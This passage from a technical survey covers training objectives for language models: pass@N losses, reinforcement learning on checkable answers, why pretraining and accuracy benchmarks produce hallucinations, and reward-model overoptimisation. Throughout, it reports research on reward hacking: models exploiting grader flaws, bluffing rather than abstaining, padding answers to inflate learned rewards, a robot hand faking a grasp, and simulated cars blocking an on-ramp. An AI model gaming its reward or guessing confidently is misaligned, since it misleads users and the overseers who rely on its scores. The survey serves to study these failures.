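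The model became overconfident during training. It gave more and more probability to its most likely answer on the test problems, but by the end only a small share of its high-confidence answers were right. An overconfident model usually repeats the same mistake when it makes another attempt. Late in the first pass, training on the easiest problems was already worsening results at 256 attempts.

Log loss doesn't favour overconfidence on new problems. In the example with two models, the first has an average log loss of 2.8 nats on the right answers and the second 1.2, so held-out loss would favour the second. Overconfidence develops during training, when the model can keep lowering its loss by assigning probabilities ever closer to 1 to the answers it has seen. It then also assigns high probabilities to its wrong answers on other problems.

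Chen, Raventós and colleagues' remedy is to train on the chance of producing the right answer at least once in $N$ attempts. If the model gives that answer a probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big).$$

Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

With $N=256$, this factor is 0.88 when $p$ is 0.1% and 0.03 when $p$ is 2%. When 256 attempts at a problem are likely to include a right answer, the model learns little from it, and harder problems have more influence.

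On MATH, the loss worked best when its $N$ was close to the number of attempts in the test, so the developer choosing $N$ has to know in advance how many attempts people will make.

The effect was weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning. After five passes, the model with ordinary training scored 9.9% with one attempt and 60.9% with 64, while the model trained on an approximate version of the new loss scored 7.8% and 64.3%. Between the third and fifth passes, the ordinary model's score with 64 attempts fell by less than a percentage point, so the steep decline in the table may occur largely when the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

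Chen, Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to write formal proofs that a proof checker can verify. Applying the new loss to whole proofs raised its success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark only from 37.4% to 38.7%. By applying the loss to each step of a proof instead, they could train five models ranging from narrow to wide search. With the attempts split among them, the five models solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts.

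### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

When a program can check answers, developers can use that program in training as well as in testing. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes the usual method. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each reward with the group's average. If 2 attempts out of 8 are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

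The average reward is the model's single-attempt accuracy, so here developers train directly on the task metric. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on such training, notes that a grading program always gives the same answer the same score and costs almost nothing to run, but many tasks, such as giving helpful advice, can't be checked this way. A model can also learn to exploit flaws in whatever grades it.

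A group of attempts at a problem provides no training signal if all of them are right or all are wrong, because no attempt then scores differently from the group's average. With 16 attempts per group, almost every group contains both right and wrong attempts if the model solves the problem 30% of the time, but only 1.6% of groups do if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time. The method therefore depends on the model's coverage from pretraining, and it mostly strengthens answers that the model can already find.

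The reward does not favour variety. A model that can use three correct methods receives the same reward whether it uses all three or only one. If one method happens to appear more often among the correct attempts, training strengthens it, so it appears even more often.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares a Qwen 2.5 model's correct solutions before and after training with GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All three measures of diversity fell on all six maths benchmarks. One measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 0.48 to 0.44 on the harder OlympiadBench.

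A model's correct solutions can become less varied without the model solving fewer problems. If it always uses the same sound method on a problem, it will solve that problem on every attempt. Pass@N falls only if the model produces correct answers less often on problems where it often fails, as the fine-tuned Llama model did.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's existing distribution of answers and doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tested this on a trillion-parameter model by tracking its success at one attempt and at 1,024. Success at 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off without falling, while success at one attempt kept climbing. The later phase looks like sharpening, but the early rise counts against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens. Some of that rise may have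 come from the model learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts.

Changing the training problems can also help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) looked for problems at the edge of a model's ability and used a teacher to guide the model on a few of them, so that training had some successful attempts to reinforce. Success within 256 attempts improved more consistently than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the teacher supplied information that the model lacked, the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have extended the range of problems it could solve.

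Another option is to reward a model for the best of $N$ attempts instead of for each attempt separately. Chow and colleagues derived a training objective for this in 2024. Like the modified fine-tuning loss, it pushes the model less strongly toward putting all its probability on one answer, and a user who makes only one attempt may get a worse result.

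## Language-model loss and factual errors

Repeated attempts help only when something can identify the correct one. A person who asks a language model for someone's birthday usually gets a single answer and has no program to check it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

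Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining on log loss produces hallucinations even if every training text is true. They also argue that most tests of finished models reward guessing, which gives developers little reason to reduce hallucinations.

### From writing statements to judging them

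The argument begins with a finite set of plausible texts, split into valid texts ($V$) and errors ($E$). The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a text it generates is in $E$.

The same model can also judge whether a text is valid. Suppose it accepts a text if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. In the test, half the texts come from $p$ and half are errors picked at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share it misjudges, then

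$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects all have low probabilities under $\hat p$. If the model is calibrated, it generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in real text. There are only $|V|$ valid texts, and each low-probability one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so few of the low-probability texts the model generates can be valid and the rest are errors.

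Suppose each text states the birthday of one of 1,000 people, and real text mentions everyone equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. A true statement about a familiar person has a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold of 1/364,000. Any statement about an unfamiliar person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The model therefore misclassifies 200 true statements as errors, which make up 10% of the test, and classifies everything else correctly. With $\delta=0$, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because 20% of the model's statements are about unfamiliar people, and 364 out of 365 of those give the wrong date.

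### Why log loss keeps the calibration term small

Let $T$ be the set of texts that the model accepts. The calibration term is

$$\delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|,$$

the difference between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in real text.

A model could avoid all errors by writing only about the 800 familiar people. It would then give their birthdays a total probability of 1 instead of 0.8, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the inequality would no longer imply any errors. But its log loss on new text would be infinite, because new text also mentions the other 200 people, whose birthdays the model gives zero probability.

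Log loss also discourages smaller departures. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of every text in $T$ by $s$ and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At $s=1$, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, so lowering $s$ slightly reduces the loss if the model generates these texts too often, and raising it slightly reduces the loss if the model generates them too rarely. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has $\delta=0$, provided that the model class can represent this rescaling.

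The loss in this argument is the expected loss on text from $p$, not the loss on the training examples. A model that only recited its training examples would make no errors and fit those examples perfectly, but it would fit new text badly. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the true distribution minimizes the expected loss, and that distribution contains no errors either. Errors arise because the training data is finite. When nothing in the training text indicates which of 365 dates is right, giving each date equal probability has the lowest expected loss, and a statement generated from those probabilities names a single date that is usually wrong.

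Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that gives every text the same probability also has $\delta=0$, even though nearly everything it writes is false.

### Facts that appear once

By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that a new statement is about someone the training text never mentions roughly equals the share of statements in the text whose subject appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large training text are about people it mentions only once, about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people it never mentions. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will also be about such people, and the model has to guess their birthdays.

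Kalai and colleagues prove this for questions whose answers follow no pattern. Each question $c$ has one right answer, drawn at random, and $|E_c|$ wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question which no other example answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ge \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

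With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and $\delta=0$, the lower bound on the error rate is 18% for 100 million examples, about 8% for a million, and below zero for 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate hardly exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible in large samples.

The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many never appear at all. The model may still answer correctly for those that appear once, since it may have memorised each from a single obituary.

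Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the bound, because a calibrated model copies how often the text answers each kind of question. If the text answers 30% of questions about obscure people's birthdays with a date, the model also gives a date 30% of the time, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

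### Errors outside the bound

The bound doesn't apply to a model that developers have trained further to abstain. Such a model answers "I don't know" much more often than that answer appears in its pretraining text, so $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that never hallucinates because it has a database of answers and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the models that pretraining produces. The singleton bound also doesn't apply to a model that looks facts up, because that bound assumes that the training text is the model's only source of information.

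A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear several times, in publication lists and other works, but models have often invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, suggests that poor representations could be the cause.

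The first inequality covers errors of this kind, because a misspecified model class can't distinguish valid from invalid outputs well, however much data it has. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model gives "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two prompts are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong.

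DeepSeek-V3 receives the word DEEPSEEK as a few multi-letter tokens. When asked to count the Ds in ten trials, it answered two or three instead of one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word first and counted correctly.

Critics have questioned what counts as a hallucination in this theory. *Innovation* (2026) explains that under Kalai and Vempala's 2024 definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it states something absent from Wikipedia. That definition would count a true birthday missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination, but not a false birthday printed there. The 2025 version avoids the first problem by letting $E$ be any set of false statements, but it avoids the second only by assuming that the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors than their lower bounds require, because real training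 text contains falsehoods that models repeat.

The theory also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

### Calibration after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning with rewards learned from preference data. It can considerably change the model's calibration, which is how closely the probability it assigns to an answer matches how often that answer is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

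In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala blames post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. The GPT-4 comparison doesn't test this explanation, because the only possible answers were A, B, C and D.

A loss of calibration, as measured by $\delta$, isn't always bad. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure is badly calibrated by this measure because its output no longer matches its pretraining text. It can still be well calibrated in the everyday sense if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

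### A metric that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average.

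Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer. Answering then earns

$$p-L(1-p)$$

on average, which is above zero when $p>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the examiner sets $L/(1+L)=t$, which gives

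$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points for $t=0.75$ and $0.9/0.1=9$ points for $t=0.9$. The 2025 paper prints 2 for the first case, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 version prints 3. On average, a model that is 80% sure gains $0.8-0.6=0.2$ points by answering under the first penalty and loses $1.8-0.8=1$ point under the second. The 0.8 threshold for abstaining on unfamiliar images came from the same formula with a penalty of 4.

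A single penalty tests only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of $t$. Unlike a proper scoring rule for probabilities, it doesn't reward a model for being 99% sure instead of 91%.

The difference in scoring matters for real models. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues (2026) used it to compare two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
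|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini averages −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05, so both do worse than a program that always says "I don't know", which scores 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a similar comparison, with accuracies of 24% and 22% and error rates of 75% and 26%.

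Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often uses the same scores as rewards. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that guessing is then never worse than abstaining during training either. A developer who trains directly on the task metric can still get a model that bluffs, because the problem is in the metric itself, not in a mismatch between the metric and the training objective.

This part of the argument concerns how accuracy benchmarks reward guessing, and it doesn't measure how much hallucination they cause. This incentive can't be decisive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. But search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model graded on accuracy still scores better by guessing when a search finds nothing.

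### Grading with penalties

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of metric affects a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table gives accuracy and error rates without and with this check when the question doesn't specify how errors are scored. Each error rate is the accuracy minus the average score with an error penalty of 1, so rounding could shift it by a point.

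| Model | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, however, every model scored better with the check.

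Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Without the consistency check, stating a penalty of 1 raised the average score of GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 and that of Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check improved the scores further for all four models.

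With open rubrics, the method also raised accuracy slightly when there was no penalty, from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. In this version, the model was instructed never to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result shows that a developer can use one method for tests with and without a penalty if the question states the scoring rule. It does not show that abstaining improves accuracy.

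The models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* found a similar problem on GSM8K, where leading models rarely abstained even when the prompt stated a penalty of 100 for wrong answers. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, yet many of their answers were wrong.

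### Training with penalties

If instructions aren't enough, a developer can penalize wrong answers during training. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained separate models with different values of $\lambda$. Each tended to do best when the test penalty was close to its training penalty, so no single model was best at every penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the reward for abstaining instead. Across several models and datasets, this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

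These results fit the earlier finding that language models guess or abstain on unfamiliar questions depending on which scored better in training. But a model can also learn to abstain too much. Suppose that, with $\lambda=1$, it attempts a hard question eight times, answering wrongly six times and abstaining twice. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions are 0.75 above average and the wrong answers 0.25 below. Training then makes abstaining more likely, even though the model might have found the right answer in a later attempt. Once it abstains in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal and it learns nothing more from the question.

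*KARL* (2026) describes an abstention trap. It reports that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are common early in training, and that a fixed reward scheme can then prevent accuracy from improving or even reduce it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also describes a collapse in training with error penalties and proposes a fix. A penalty that suits grading a finished model may therefore work poorly as a training reward, because a model that still has much to learn needs to keep attempting answers.

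*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses the other limitation, that a model trained with a fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. Its method trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. Across several benchmarks and model sizes, the trained models largely kept their general abilities, and their calibration was competitive with that of other methods.

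Users rarely state a target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is an invented expansion of an acronym, which does less harm than a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. Without a stated target, the model has to infer from the question how much harm a mistake would do. It may also do better to hedge or ask what the user means than to give a definite answer or say "I don't know", but it gets no credit for hedging or asking under a score with only three outcomes.

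## Reward models trained on human preferences

No program can check whether a summary or a piece of advice is good, so developers ask people. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and train a reward model on many such comparisons to score any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

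### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, so the loss on each comparison is

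$$\log\big(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\big).$$

The reward model's training loss is log loss on the person's choice between two options. When the model's scores for the options differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the chosen option has the higher score and 2.13 if it has the lower one.

The policy usually starts as a language model fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Calling this starting point $\pi_0$, training maximises

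$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_0$, because the reward model was trained on few answers unlike those that $\pi_0$ produces. If training reached the exact optimum, each answer's probability would be its probability under $\pi_0$ multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda=1$, if one answer scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 7.4. With $\lambda=0.5$, the ratio is multiplied by 55.

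The reward model is a proxy for human comparisons, which are themselves a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that raters may choose answers that only appear to match their intent. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Most experiments examine only how well the reward model stands in for human preferences. Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers replace the people with a large "gold" reward model, treat its scores as the truth, and train a smaller reward model on its choices. This lets them measure the gold reward at every stage, but it doesn't test whether raters prefer the right things.

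### Reward variance

Benchmarks usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an accurate reward model can still be nearly useless for training a policy, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Developers usually train the policy with policy gradient methods, which compare each score with the average, as in training on checkable answers. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own parameter, the slope of the expected reward for answer $y$ is

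$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. Suppose the policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. If they score 1 and 0, the slopes are 0.25 and −0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the order is still right but the slopes are only 0.005 and −0.005, so the objective is nearly flat.

Razin and colleagues use reward variance to measure how well a reward model separates a policy's answers. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the answers the policy generates for a prompt. A large difference in score between two answers adds little to this variance if the policy almost never generates them. The same reward model can therefore separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly.

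They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3},$$

whether the reward in question is the learned one or the true one. Cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum time by ten. The gradient can't quickly recover either, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. A developer could raise the variance a hundredfold by multiplying every score by 10, but the good answers would stand out no better from the rest. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

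### An accurate reward model that taught slowly

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons that the gold reward had labelled. The five differed in how many of the training prompts came with pairs of Pythia's own answers instead of pairs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between the gold scores without changing their order.

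| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia on each reward for six passes through the prompts. The true reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the gold reward.

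After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when measured on Pythia's own answers and −0.51 on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but unhelpful, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy isn't always negatively related to progress.

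The advantage of high variance is also temporary. In long training runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model than with the gold reward, and it sometimes fell. With accurate reward models, the policy usually reached a given true reward while staying closer to its starting point. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, however close together its scores are.

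### What benchmarks predict

Developers often pick a reward model from a public leaderboard, which works fairly well for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with best-of-N performance. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones.

RewardBench 2 reports that its benchmark is helpful for RLHF, but only if the reward model and the policy descend from the same base model. Otherwise the trained policy can be much worse, even with a reward model that scores near the top. Razin and colleagues similarly found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy being trained. The reward model with the lowest score on the original RewardBench had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it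 was too inaccurate.

Two reward models with similar benchmark results can have opposite effects on the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two such models, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. The reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other's average score collapsed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a similar result from Wen and colleagues (2024).

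A reward model's size may predict the quality of the policy trained with it better than its benchmark score does. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained with the largest reward model (72 billion parameters) did best on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. RewardBench scores generally tracked reward model quality, but a higher score didn't necessarily mean a better policy.

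*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well three benchmarks of personal preferences predict how reward models rank in actual use. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the rank correlation was 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two. All the published correlations are multiples of 1/35, which is what we would expect if only six reward models were ranked. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence about any of the benchmarks.

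Benchmarks for reward models might improve if they counted some mistakes more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong scores are harmless in policy gradient training, and some help. The paper's measure of accuracy weights errors by the harm they do. It usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

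### Overoptimisation

A policy that trains quickly on an imperfect reward also reaches the point where the reward misleads it sooner. Gao and colleagues charted this in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the learned ones had between 3 million and 3 billion. They measured how far a policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ and found that the gold reward followed

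$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-N selection and

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at $d=2.5$ and is back at zero at $d=5$. The peak corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers and the return to zero to picking from about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-N selection does in practice, though it also uses more KL for the same improvement.

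Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for selections from up to 60,000 answers. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves fell more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of a gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

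Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ the largest KL that the policy may reach, the gain in true reward is at most

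$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $m$ normal draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $p=0.01$ and $M=300{,}000$, $m$ is about 6,000 and the limit is 4.2 standard deviations. A policy needs a KL of at least 8.7 nats to reach it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7.

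Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, apart from a constant. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted hardly better than $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990), but both fitted far better than $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803). The researchers located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer with only human comparisons doesn't have.

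The theory explains why gains level off, but not why the true reward would fall. To show that the limit can be reached, it uses a score that is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the comparisons. Raising that estimate can't lower the true reward on average, so such a fall can happen only if the reward model's scores differ from the best estimate.

### Selecting for error

When a reward model is used to choose the best of many answers, the highest score tends to overstate that answer's quality, even if the model's errors are purely random. Suppose each answer's true quality and the error in its score are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages $3.24\times\sqrt2$, or about 4.6. Quality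 and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that score, about 2.3, is true quality. Choosing by true quality instead would give an average of 3.2.

More selection still helps in this case. The highest-scoring of a million answers has a score of about 6.9 and a true quality of about 3.4. Gao and colleagues prove that normal errors of this kind cannot make the true reward fall as the score rises, so the fall in their experiments must have another cause.

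One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the error exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z^2$ for every $z$ above 1, so that one answer in 10,000 has an error above 100. The higher-scoring of two answers has an average true quality of about 0.43. The highest-scoring of 1,000 typically scores about 38, but its true quality averages 0.08, because it is nearly always the answer with the largest error. With a million answers, the average true quality of the highest-scoring one is 0.003.

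*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty doesn't rule this out. With the errors above, the policy could write answers that score over a million once in every 100,000 attempts, when they would otherwise appear once in a trillion. The average score would rise by at least 10, the KL would be about 0.00015 nats, and the true quality would hardly change. The proof doesn't show that training finds such policies. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

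Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They searched for text with extreme scores, but the highest-scoring text they found was only about 2 points above average, and a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

Gao and colleagues favour dependent errors as the explanation for the falling curves. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the comparisons that raters made, and the reward model learned to score length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons. The score keeps rising, although the extra length no longer makes the answers better. Planners similarly exploit errors in a learned dynamics model.

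### Penalties and their conditions

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. In their runs, policies that had moved equally far earned the same gold reward whatever the size of the penalty. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if it has correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when cars behave normally. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked a motorway on-ramp,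 which kept the main road fast but left the drivers behind them stuck.

Let $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ be the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta R\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\Delta\tilde R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]-1.$$

Here $\pi/\pi_0$ is the frequency of a given situation and action under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}=1.2$, the true gain is at least 0.35. If the policy moves further from the base policy for the same proxy gain, so that $\sqrt{\chi^2}=2$, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a true gain.

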